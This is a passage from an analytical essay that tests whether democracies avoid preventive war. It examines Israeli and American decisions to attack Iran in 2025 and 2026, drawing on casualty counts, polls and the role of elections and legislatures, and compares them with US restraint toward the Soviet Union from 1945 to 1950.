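By 2012 Israelis were openly debating an attack on Iran, which they had no chance to do before the raids of 1981 and 2007. If voters restrain democratic leaders from preventive attacks, the effect should be visible here, but there is little sign of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Where does the Israeli security establishment stand on attacking Iran?* describes speculation in May 2012 that an election planned for September had ruled out an attack until afterwards. That would be a real electoral effect, though only a postponement. None of these accounts describes the Knesset blocking anything. Ya'alon and Steinitz may have been thinking of their voters when they wavered, but Barak mentions only their questions and the looks on their faces.

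American influence is harder to measure. President Barack Obama relied on sanctions and diplomacy while saying that all options were open. Olmert, Ashkenazi, Dagan and Yuval Diskin, a former head of the internal security service, all opposed an attack by Israel alone. Olmert told Makovsky that Israel had to try to act with the United States before resorting to an operation of its own. American reluctance mattered, if only because prominent Israelis did not want to fight without American support. It is uncertain whether it changed the minds of any of the eight ministers.

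The best-documented restraint came in 2010 from the army chief, Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad, Dagan, and later from a handful of ministers. Schweller's explanation relies on the public to restrain its leaders, but Ashkenazi and Dagan were appointed officials who held back an elected government.

One part of the episode does depend on Israel's form of government. Dagan could tell the prime minister that Israeli rules gave the authority to start a war to the security cabinet, not to him. Barak also accepted that he needed a majority. Nobody could safely have raised either point in a personal dictatorship. But a ruling party committee or a military junta can also outvote its leader, so this restraint comes from sharing power at the top and does not require voters.

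Netanyahu may also have been less determined than Barak's story implies. He said in 2012 that he was "not eager to go to war" and would be "very happy" if sanctions worked, and the threat of an Israeli attack was a good way to get other countries to impose them. If he was partly bluffing, he needed less restraining. His attack on Iran in June 2025 shows that he was eventually willing to attack, but not that he had been ready to in 2010.

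## The twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025

Netanyahu attacked Iran thirteen years after the last of the opportunities that Barak described. According to Just Security, early on 13 June 2025 some 200 Israeli aircraft, along with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran, struck nuclear sites, missile launchers, radars and airfields, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in return, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 24 June. Israel's motive was similar to its motive for the reactor raids of 1981 and 2007, but Iraq and Syria had not retaliated. The case therefore tests Schweller's claim more directly than the raids do, if the fighting counts as a war.

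### The attack, the American strikes and the ceasefire

Israeli and later American aircraft hit almost every stage of Iran's nuclear industry. In September, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) listed seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the plants at Isfahan that convert uranium and make fuel. The strikes also hit an unfinished heavy-water reactor and several workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) also listed targets unrelated to uranium, including dozens of missile factories and the bases of the Basij, the regime's militia.

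Fordow lies deep underground, and many Israelis doubted that their air force could destroy it alone. Early on 22 June (still 21 June in Washington), American forces bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Just Security describes this as the first direct American military attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Kennan had thought the separation of powers would bring too many people into such a decision, but President Donald Trump ordered the attack without asking Congress to vote.

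Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and on 23 June Trump announced a ceasefire. The Jewish Press (2025) reports that Netanyahu briefed his ministers on the terms but did not ask them to vote.

Netanyahu announced that Israel had sent Iran's nuclear project "to oblivion", and Fortune (2025) quotes Trump calling the sites "totally destroyed". According to The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran's nuclear program back by months* (2025), a preliminary American assessment put the delay at months, while Israel believed it was several years. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports a later American estimate, from that summer, that the delay was up to a year. Iran also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which withdrew its inspectors and could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. If the American estimates are right,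 Israel delayed the power shift it feared but did not prevent it, and the shift became harder to see coming.

### Who died, and whether it was a war

Israeli attacks killed far more people than Iranian ones. Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs put the Iranian dead at 1,060. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in the United States, counted 1,190 and tried to sort them into soldiers and civilians. Israel lost 32 civilians and one off-duty soldier. UCDP, a database of armed conflicts at Uppsala University, estimates 1,222 deaths in fighting between the two countries in 2025, which is close to the activists' count plus Israel's 33 dead.

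| Source | Whose deaths | Military | Civilian | Unidentified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation of Martyrs | Iranian | not given | not given | not given | 1,060 |
| Human Rights Activists in Iran | Iranian | 435 | 436 | 319 | 1,190 |
| Israeli figures | Israeli | 1 | 32 | 0 | 33 |
| UCDP, all of 2025 | Both sides | not separated | not separated | not separated | 1,222 |

UCDP concludes that the conflict reached the level of war for the first time in 2025. But UCDP counts both soldiers and civilians killed in fighting or bombardment (Pettersson 2025, *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*). The Correlates of War rule that Schweller adopted is narrower, requiring 1,000 battle-related deaths of combatants within twelve months (Sarkees 2023, *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*). Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* confirms that the project's founders counted "military personnel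 only".

By that rule the fighting of June 2025 probably was not a war. Even if every unidentified person on the activists' list was a soldier, the documented military deaths on both sides total 755, about 250 short of the threshold. The true number could be higher, since Netanyahu claimed that Israel had killed "hundreds of regime operatives" on the last morning alone, and a government that has lost many soldiers may not want to publish the figure.

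The rule thus excludes the case because many of the dead were civilians, which is an awkward reason. Schweller adopted the threshold long before this war, so he cannot have chosen it to save his claim from this case. But twelve days of bombing and missile fire between two states, with more than 1,200 people killed, is surely the kind of fight the theory is about. Coders might also treat these twelve days and the war that began in February 2026 as one war with a break in it, as the project's rules allow, which would change the total.

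### Uranium, weapons work and missiles

Israel explained its reasons most fully in a letter of 17 June to the Security Council from its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, attached to Danon's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). Sa'ar wrote that Iran was rapidly producing highly enriched uranium, had sped up secret work on nuclear weapons, and planned to make 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years.

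The IAEA's figures support what Sa'ar wrote about uranium. The May edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched up to 60%, almost 50% more than in February. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and most of the work needed to reach that level has been done by the time uranium is at 60%. A change at the Fordow plant the previous December had raised its output to more than 34 kilograms a month. The agency's estimate for 13 June was 440.9 kilograms. No other state without nuclear weapons had produced such material, and the agency called this a "serious concern". On 12 June, the day before the attack, Iran told the agency that it would open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and install faster centrifuges at Fordow. Iran replied to its critics that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does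 not prohibit enrichment to 60%.

Sa'ar's claim about secret weapons work is much harder to support. The IAEA had just finished a long investigation of Iran's past nuclear activities. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) reports that the agency concluded Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), Iran also kept material or equipment from that programme in storage from 2009 to 2018. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) notes that the agency found "no credible indications" of such a programme in the present.

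In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reports an American assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. Trump said Iran was "weeks" away from a weapon. Sherman (2025) checked his statement for PolitiFact and found that experts' estimates for a launch-ready bomb ranged from months to two years.

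Israeli intelligence had reportedly learned that Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon. Israel has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't judge it. One piece of evidence against this is that in May IAEA inspectors found that Iran had equipment ready at Isfahan to make uranium metal, which a bomb's core requires, but had not put any nuclear material into it. But Iran had for four years denied the IAEA the access it would need to look for work on an explosive device, so the agency's failure to find a weapons programme is weaker evidence than it would be with full access. American agencies had other ways of looking and didn't find one either.

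No agency comparable to the IAEA inspects missile factories, and Israel's figures varied. Sa'ar wrote of 10,000 missiles in three years, while Netanyahu claimed a week later to have removed a threat of 20,000. The danger was real, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024. Whatever the right number, Israel cited a three-year production plan, which is a forecast about the balance of power, as a reason to fight now.

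### Prevention, preemption or one more round

The Israeli army called the attack "preemptive" in its first announcement. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations claimed to have indications that Iran was planning a new attack on several fronts. If Israeli leaders believed this, the war was at least partly preemptive. But Israel has produced no evidence of such a plan, and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that Iran had not launched an armed attack and was not about to. Just Security lists Iranian threats from the preceding months, but they mostly concern retaliation. In late May, for example, Iran's army commander Abdolrahim Mousavi promised a "decisive strike" if Israel made "another mistake".

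Sa'ar used the word "imminent" for the nuclear programme as well as for Iranian attacks. But a state can be close to acquiring a weapon without being close to using it, and if attacking to stop it from acquiring one counted as preemption, the Osirak raid would too. Even if Israel was right and Iran was about to assemble a bomb, attacking to stop that was preventive. The disagreement between Israeli and American intelligence therefore affects whether the attack was wise or lawful more than how to classify it.

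A third reading is that Israel didn't start a war in June 2025, because one was already under way. In *Just Security*, the lawyers Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany argue that Iran had been fighting Israel through Hezbollah, the Houthis and other allies since October 2023, and that the two states had also attacked each other directly. Iran fired on Israel in April 2024, after Israel killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus, and again that October, after Israel killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. Israel responded both times with strikes inside Iran. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Primacy of Jus in Bello in an Ongoing Armed Conflict* (2025) makes a similar argument and suggests the conflict might go back to 1979. UCDP dates it to 2018, when Israel began hitting Iranian forces in Syria.

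This fairly describes relations between the two countries. It could also help Schweller, who wrote about democracies *initiating* wars. But more than seven months had passed since the last direct exchange, and no earlier exchange was on the scale of June 2025. Cohen and Shany were also answering a legal question, whether Israel needed a new justification for this attack, and a state can escalate an existing conflict for preventive reasons. Israel and Egypt, for example, had been raiding each other for years before the Sinai Campaign. The lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose view Cohen and Shany dispute, had already pointed out that Israeli leaders said their purpose was to stop a future nuclear threat, and he saw no reason to "reorient ourselves" to a different one.

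Israeli leaders' public statements support Milanovic. Sa'ar called the attack "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and Netanyahu said that without it Israel "would have soon faced the danger of annihilation". Because these statements were made to win support, they are weaker evidence than the diaries and minutes from 1956. But the attack's opening targets and timing are consistent with what the leaders said.

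Between 2010 and 2012, Israel's army chief doubted that his forces could carry out a successful strike on Iran, Iran and Hezbollah could have retaliated forcefully, and Obama preferred sanctions. By June 2025, Israel could reach Iran with hundreds of aircraft and drones, it had crippled Hezbollah and much of Iran's air defence, and Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement had expired.

Netanyahu wanted to attack because he feared Iran's nuclear programme, which he had wanted to stop long before Iran became weak. The fall in Iran's conventional power over the previous year explains why he attacked in 2025, though such a decline is unusual before a preventive war. Iran was also likely to repair its air defences, so Israeli leaders could expect worse odds later even without an Iranian bomb.

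There were other motives too. Public discussion in Israel turned to toppling the regime as the bombing went well, and Netanyahu boasted of striking the regime's symbols. His coalition had also nearly collapsed the day before the attack, in a dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men. The crisis may have made the date more convenient, but Israel could not have set up its secret drone bases in Iran within a week. The feared power shift looks like the main cause, more clearly than in 1956, when Israel's leaders also wanted territory.

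A peaceful settlement may have been possible. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran made roughly the kind of concession that Fearon thinks can avert a preventive war, and inspectors monitored its compliance from January 2016. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one. On 12 June 2025, according to The Times of Israel (2025), Trump was again "committed to diplomatic resolution", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel Carries Out Major Strikes Across Iran* (2025) notes that Israel attacked only days before a scheduled American meeting with Iran. Sa'ar wrote that diplomacy had "proved ineffective". After 2018, each side had good reason to doubt that the other would keep a new agreement.

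### The cabinet, the Knesset and the polls

On the night of 12 June the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, presented the final plan to the cabinet. An official had told reporters that the security cabinet was meeting about a hostage deal with Hamas. Israel National News reports that the ministers approved the attack by a show of hands. When the commanders reached their bunker, the pilots were already in the air. Netanyahu said afterwards that all the ministers had supported the decision. Their approval was no great surprise, since Israel Hayom had judged in *Ministers' hawkish posture suggests PM would have votes to strike Iran* (2023) that a majority would probably vote for a strike.

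The Knesset as a body learned of the attack at the same time as the public. Under Israeli law, starting a war requires a decision by the government, which need only notify parliament as soon as it can. Yair Lapid, the leader of the opposition, and Benny Gantz, who had left Netanyahu's war cabinet a year earlier, both supported the attack.

Most of the Israeli public also supported the attack, according to polls taken after it began. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *"Rising Lion" Survey* (2025), conducted from 15 to 17 June, 82% of Jewish Israelis supported the decision to attack, and another 10% supported it but thought the timing was wrong. Among Arab citizens, 11% supported it and 65% opposed it. The institute interviewed only 143 people in Arabic, so the Arab figures are rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. A poll on 15 and 16 June by the Institute for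 National Security Studies, reported in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Domestic Response to Operation "Rising Lion"* (2025), found 88% support among Jews and 73% in the population as a whole.

Israelis were surveyed while under missile fire, when people tend to rally behind their government. Trust in Netanyahu and the government rose during the war and soon fell back. But the public did not support everything its leaders did. In the same week, 60.5% wanted to end the war in Gaza. Earlier in the year, a majority had attributed renewed fighting there to political motives, whereas only 18% attributed the attack on Iran to such motives.

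One of the Israel Democracy Institute's questions comes close to testing the moral part of Schweller's theory. The pollsters asked how far Israel should consider the suffering of Iranian civilians when planning operations. Among Jewish respondents, 73% answered "not at all" or "to a fairly small extent". They were under attack and might have answered differently a month earlier. Even so, their answers give little sign of a citizenry "naturally repulsed" by preventive war.

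Arab citizens fit the theory better, though perhaps not for the reason Schweller gives. Most of them wanted Israel to take Iranian suffering into account. But 64% were also very worried about their own and their families' safety, compared with 19% of Jews, and 68% thought Netanyahu had acted mainly for political reasons. Fear and distrust may explain their opposition just as well as moral objection does. In any case, no party that depended mainly on their votes was in the government.

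No minister, general or opposition leader seems to have restrained Netanyahu this time. He never consulted the voters, but judging by the polls, they probably would not have stopped him.

### How strong Iran was

Schweller's exception for weak opponents is hard to apply to Iran. Israel controlled the skies within days and lost no pilots. Yet Zamir had told the aircrews beforehand that "some of you will not return", so Israel's commanders did not expect an easy win. ACLED's *Twelve days that shook the region* (2025) calls Iran a "distant but powerful adversary" and finds that its missiles were more dangerous to Israel than anything earlier in the Gaza war. Iran killed 32 Israeli civilians in twelve days, while rockets, missiles and drones from Gaza, Lebanon and Yemen had killed just over 40 in more than 600 days.

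Israel was therefore clearly stronger than Iran when it attacked, but Iran could still do it significant harm. By regional standards, Iran was closer to a serious rival than Iraq or Syria had been when Israel bombed their reactors, but probably less of a match for Israel than Egypt had seemed in 1956.

Neither attacker fits the great-power claim. Israel is not a great power. The United States is, but Iran was far weaker, and Trump joined a war that Israel had started, when Iran had few defences left. His strikes do show that a democratic great power will use force against a weaker state's nuclear programme when it expects small losses. Bush had declined to do so in Syria in 2007.

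## The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire of June 2025, the United States and Israel together carried out hundreds of air strikes across Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start. American and Iranian negotiators had been holding talks in Geneva. According to Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), the Omani mediators confirmed that Iran had agreed to important concessions on enrichment. The United States, a democratic great power, helped start this war, whereas in 2025 it had joined one that Israel began.

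### From the first strikes to the blockade

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states that had taken no part in the attack. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record and raised fuel prices around the world. Hezbollah and Israel resumed fighting in March, and Israel began occupying southern Lebanon. The Iranian regime survived Khamenei's death, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

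Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April (7 April in Washington). Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran but later extended the ceasefire indefinitely. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. Trump then declared the ceasefire over, although talks were to continue (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*).

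By December the fighting between the United States and Iran was mostly about shipping. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December reported that the American blockade had redirected at least 163 vessels and that tankers were still being attacked. Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable. Trump argued that the blockade made both a peace deal and further American attacks unnecessary, but said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

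Estimates of Iranian deaths range from 3,375, according to the United Nations humanitarian office, to 7,650, according to the human rights group Hengaw. Lebanon's health ministry counts 4,386 deaths in Lebanon. At least 13 American service members died in the first 40 days, and Israel's death toll was 23 by late April, according to one count. The Pentagon estimated in November that the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion.

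This was very probably a war even by the Correlates of War rule, which requires 1,000 deaths and counts only combatants. Soldiers made up at least 37% of the Iranian dead on the activists' list for June 2025, counting everyone unidentified as a civilian. The same share of the lowest estimate for 2026 would be about 1,230 soldiers. The share may have been different in 2026, but it would have to be below about 30% to bring the number under 1,000.

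### What the two governments said they wanted

Israel gave much the same reasons as in 2025. It said Iran's nuclear programme and missiles threatened its existence, and it called the attack "pre-emptive". But it also confirmed that it had planned the operation with the United States for many months. Chatham House concludes from this that the war was a preventive war of choice, launched while Iran's forces were still relatively easy to destroy. The planning alone doesn't prove that, since armies prepare for many attacks they never make. Chatham House also saw no sign of an imminent Iranian attack on American forces in the region, which is stronger evidence that the war was preventive.

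The American reasons are harder to identify because they kept changing. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) sorts them into three groups: protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime, and defending the United States or its allies against a range of threats.

She doubts that the protesters were the main reason for the strikes. In January the Iranian government killed more than 7,000 people, perhaps as many as 30,000, and Trump promised that help was on its way. The strikes began about a month after the killing peaked. By then the administration had turned from the protesters to its demands in the nuclear talks.

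Trump named intercontinental missiles that "could soon reach the American homeland" among the threats to the United States. Chatham House puts that capability five to ten years away. He also said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, whose sites he had called "totally destroyed" the year before. If Trump sincerely feared the missiles, he went to war over something that would probably not have happened until he had left office. He would then have been reasoning preventively, and looking much further ahead than Levy and Brodie expect of elected leaders. He may instead have had little fear of the missiles and wanted a reason for war that would alarm Americans.

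### Rubio's argument about imminence

According to Chatham House, international law allows a state to strike first only when the enemy has readied its forces for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the threat to Americans was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would immediately retaliate against American forces. "We were not going to sit there and absorb a blow," he said, in remarks quoted in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. He did not claim that Iran had decided to launch an attack.

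The article's first objection is that this argument doubles the usual uncertainty. A government that strikes first normally has to predict what one adversary will do. Rubio's version requires predicting both that Israel would attack and that Iran would then attack the Americans, and someone might have persuaded either country not to.

The second objection is more damaging. Suppose one person is about to attack another, who threatens to shoot a bystander in response. The bystander may have some right to disarm the person making the threat, but a bystander who is helping to plan the attack can remove the danger by calling it off. The United States had planned the attack on Iran with Israel for months, and Trump took pride in having supplied the intelligence used to find Khamenei. As Israel's main arms supplier, the United States could also have pressed it to wait.

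Trump contradicted Rubio a few hours later. Just Security suspects that Rubio's argument was meant for a domestic audience, to explain why the administration had not asked Congress for authorisation. But Rubio had reportedly made a very similar case to congressional leaders in secret before the attack, so he did not invent it afterwards.

Even if everything Rubio said is true, his argument does little to change how the war should be classified. It explains why American forces struck when Israel did, but not why Israel attacked. Almost any government that starts a preventive war expects the target to hit back and tries to destroy the weapons it would use. Ben-Gurion wanted Egypt's bombers destroyed on the ground in 1956 for this reason. If fear of retaliation for one's own side's attack made a war preemptive, almost no war would count as preventive.

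### Whether a war against a regime is preventive

The United States and Israel wanted to replace Iran's regime as well as stop the country from building weapons. They killed Iran's leader in the opening strikes, and Trump called on Iranians to "take over your government". Under Levy's definition, a war is preventive only if a feared power shift is its primary cause, so whether this war qualifies depends partly on whether replacing the regime was a way of preventing that shift or a separate aim.

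Iran was very weak by February 2026. It had lost much of its air defence the previous June, United Nations sanctions had returned in September, the currency had collapsed in December, and mass protests had followed. A government that had long wanted to be rid of the Islamic Republic would have seen an opportunity, and one that feared Iran's recovery would have wanted to act before it happened. Both would have attacked at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which motive came first.

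The two motives are also connected. The strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, so Israel could expect to have to repeat them. That gave it the motive Powell describes, to remove a threat instead of guarding against it forever. Amikam Norkin, a former commander of Israel's air force, expressed a similar worry in October 2026, saying he did not want to see an operation in Iran "every six months or every year". A friendlier government in Tehran would have made the commitment problem much less serious, because Israel would have had less reason to fear what Iran might do with its strength.

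The Geneva talks give a little more evidence, because Iran was apparently offering to limit enrichment, a concession of the kind Fearon describes. A government worried only about uranium should have wanted to find out how much Iran would concede. The attackers may have thought that Iran would break any agreement, especially since inspectors had lost track of its enriched uranium. Or they may have wanted concessions that no Iranian government could make and survive.

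Israel's main motive was probably still preventive, since its stated fears had hardly changed since 2025. The American motive is much less clear, and any judgment about either country is tentative because it rests only on public statements. If the war was preventive, then two democracies started it, which contradicts the claim that democracies never start preventive wars.

The war does not contradict the narrower claim about great powers, because Iran was far weaker than the United States. But it raises a problem for Schweller's exception for weak opponents, which makes sense if such opponents can do little harm. Iran could not defend its own airspace, yet by closing a strait it did serious harm to voters in countries it could barely reach. Leaders who rely on an opponent's military weakness to predict how much harm a war will do may badly misjudge it.

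### Congress and American voters

Trump began the war without authorisation from Congress, although Kennan had expected the separation of powers to stop a president from doing so. D'Alessandra describes the legal opinions that make this possible. Under presidents of both parties, the Justice Department has held that a president may use force without Congress if it serves the national interest and does not amount to "war in the constitutional sense". Some officials therefore insisted that the campaign was not a war.

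The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end such operations after sixty days unless Congress approves them. Opponents tried to stop the war before that deadline, but by the end of March both chambers had narrowly defeated every resolution they had voted on. The Senate first passed one on 23 June, on the tenth attempt according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026).

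The Senate voted 50 to 48 for a resolution directing the president to withdraw forces from the war, with four Republicans joining all but one of the Democrats. The House had passed the same resolution early that month. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, notes that this was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution under the War Powers Resolution of 1973.

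The resolution's legal effect was doubtful from the start because it did not go to the president for signature, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has no legal force without being presented to him. The White House also said that the hostilities had already ended with the ceasefire of 7 April, about three weeks before the sixty-day limit expired. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless". Just over two weeks later, American and Iranian forces were fighting again.

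Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the war but could not reliably keep the country out of it. Congress may still have had some influence, because the administration needed tens of billions of dollars from it to pay for the war. By December Trump preferred a blockade to more bombing, though he had reasons besides the need for funding, including the price of oil.

American opinion was clearly against the war by then. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll released on the day of the Senate vote, only one in four Americans thought it had been worth its costs. This result doesn't show whether people objected to attacking first, because someone with no objection in principle could also have decided that the war wasn't worth it after four months of expensive petrol.

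In the congressional elections on 3 November, the Republicans lost both chambers, and Democrats won the national vote for the House by about 14 points. Many observers blamed the war, both because voters opposed it and because it had raised prices. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Americans had other grievances, but a defeat this large suggests that the war did the Republicans serious political damage.

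This is better evidence of electoral punishment than any earlier case. But Schweller's explanation depends on leaders foreseeing the punishment and holding back. Trump had campaigned on starting "no new wars", so he presumably knew that voters disliked them. He may have expected another short operation with few losses, like the one in June 2025. The Constitution also bars him from a third term, so voters could punish his party but not remove him.

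### An attack that waited for an election

Israel also held an election in the autumn, and by October its government was considering another attack on Iran. The election campaign included a public argument about whether and when to strike, which voters had not had before most of Israel's earlier attacks.

On 15 October, The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu fears Iran war before election could cost him power* reported that Israel had told Washington it would prefer military action to begin after the 27 October election. Netanyahu reportedly feared Iranian retaliation. A senior official in his party, Likud, described a country in shelters, with destroyed buildings and casualties, and said "that is what could lead to a victory for Eisenkot". Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, was Netanyahu's main challenger. Postponing the election was impractical because it required the votes of 80 of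 the Knesset's 120 members.

A week later the public broadcaster KAN reported that security officials had warned the government against attacking then, because people might see it as election interference. The Jerusalem Post's *Security officials warn striking Iran could be seen as election interference* adds that preparations were under way but that the target dates for readiness were still some way off. Following the warning may therefore have required little change to the government's plans.

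If the report about Netanyahu is right, this is the clearest case in Israel's record of a leader delaying an attack because he feared how voters would react. But the sources were anonymous, and his party had an interest in making him look cautious. Other briefings at the time suggested that he wanted to strike before the vote because he thought it would help him.

Begin, by contrast, had a reason to bomb Osirak before an election he might lose. Iraq could do little to Israel in return, whereas assessments published in the United States in 2026 suggested that Iran might respond with hundreds of ballistic missiles. On this evidence, an approaching election restrains a leader when voters are likely to suffer from the retaliation, and may encourage an attack when they are not. Two cases are too few to establish this, but it fits the part of Schweller's argument that rests on citizens' own losses.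 It does not support the part about moral revulsion.

The main opposition leaders did not argue that attacking Iran would be wrong either. Lapid saw no reason to strike before the vote and accused Netanyahu of raising tensions artificially. But he added, "I am not saying we should not attack Iran," and said that since 2024 he had favoured hitting Iran's economy and infrastructure, which he considered a tougher policy than Netanyahu's. Eisenkot said he knew of no critical development that would justify immediate action, but admitted that he no longer saw the latest intelligence.

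Netanyahu presented this caution as weakness. Al-Monitor's *Netanyahu, rivals trade attacks over Iran as clock counts down* (2026) reports that on the eve of the vote he told a television channel that Israel would be secure only if it removed the Iranian regime "from the face of the earth", and that Eisenkot would not strike Iran. He would hardly have made that accusation if he thought preventive war repelled voters.

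The lawyer Amichai Cohen raised a different objection in August, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Nexus of Security and Democracy on the Ballot*. He wrote that if reports about how the campaign to change Iran's regime was planned were accurate, the government had not fully involved all the relevant institutions. Authority over the wars since 2023 had moved between the security cabinet, a war cabinet and smaller informal groups. In 2010 Dagan could insist that only the security cabinet had the power to start a war, but that check had weakened by 2026 if Cohen's worry is justified.

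### What the result of 27 October can show

Netanyahu's coalition won 53 seats, eight short of a majority and eleven fewer than in 2022. The Straits Times' *Netanyahu bloc finishes in lead but short of majority* (2026) gives Eisenkot's bloc 48 and the two Arab party lists 19, with Likud still the largest party at 27. Azulay (2026), in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*, reports that 67 members of the new Knesset recommended Eisenkot as prime minister, which equals the combined seats of his bloc and the Arab lists.

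The Arab parties' support for Eisenkot did not commit them to joining his coalition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot receives Knessset mandate from President Isaac Herzog*. He had until the night of 6 December to announce a government or ask for two more weeks, Lubell (2026) reports in *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era*. Netanyahu was still prime minister that day, nearly six weeks after losing his majority.

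Any of several issues besides the war with Iran could account for the lost seats, so the result does not show how voters judged that war. This was the first election since the Hamas attack of October 2023, which many Israelis hold against the government. It also followed bitter disputes over the courts and over drafting ultra-Orthodox men, as well as the longest war in the country's history.

Most Arab citizens had opposed the attack of June 2025, so the war may have contributed to the Arab lists' gains by bringing out their voters, but the gains do not prove this. Other Israelis who disliked the war had little chance to vote against it, because the best-known alternatives to Netanyahu disagreed with him mainly about timing and competence. Voters can punish a government for a preventive war only if a party they are willing to support opposes it.

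## The United States from 1945 to 2003 as a comparison

Israel's record provides little evidence about the great-power claim or about how voters respond when a government openly proposes a preventive war. American decisions are more informative on both questions. The United States was the strongest state in the world when the Soviet Union, and later China, set out to build nuclear weapons, but it attacked neither. In 2003 it invaded Iraq after months of public debate and a vote in Congress.

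### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep that monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy an untrusted state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Months after the war ended, an intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet science and industry seemed likely to enable either an eventual attack on the United States or a defence against an American one. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Defence Secretary James Forrestal and the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, asked President Harry Truman to consider a plan to use about 100 atomic bombs, which planners expected to cause seven million Soviet casualties.

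Some advocates made a moral case. The anti-communist writer James Burnham argued that if war was coming anyway, a sudden blow that made it shorter and less destructive was "morally obligatory". The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against the bomb, thought an early attack would do little harm compared with a war between two nuclear powers.

Truman did not attack, but he lacked the means. Silverstone notes that in April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that no bomb was ready for immediate use. By the Berlin crisis the United States had 50 bombs, half of what the plan required, and 32 aircraft to carry them. In May 1949, according to Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have struck back in Europe. Because the atomic monopoly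 offered such poor odds of winning, Truman's restraint is weak evidence about whether moral objections would have stopped a more confident government.

Truman never ordered a crash programme to build the forces a preventive war would have needed, and worked instead on a plan for international control of nuclear weapons. A president tempted by preventive war would probably have built more bombs. But Truman believed the United States would stay well ahead for years, so he saw no reason to hurry.

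### NSC-68 and the arguments of 1950

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made American decline much easier to imagine. Between February and April 1950 Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret strategy paper for the National Security Council. *America's Cold Warrior* says he thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. His team estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs and expected it to have 200 by mid-1954, when it might be able to deliver a decisive surprise attack. The team was forecasting a large, fast shift in power toward a near-equal.

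The drafters nevertheless rejected preventive war. They called the idea "generally unacceptable to Americans" and thought a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many". They wrote that the public would probably rally to the war effort, but that responsibility for such an attack would be "morally corrosive" and many people would doubt the war was just. Their reasoning is the best evidence from inside any government for the moral part of Schweller's theory. None of the Israeli leaders who argued over attacking Egypt in 1955 is on record as saying anything like it.

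The document doesn't prove that morality decided the matter. Its drafters wanted the United States to contain the Soviet Union, so they had some interest in rejecting the alternatives. The Joint Chiefs had also written their committee's pessimistic finding about atomic attack into their emergency war plan.

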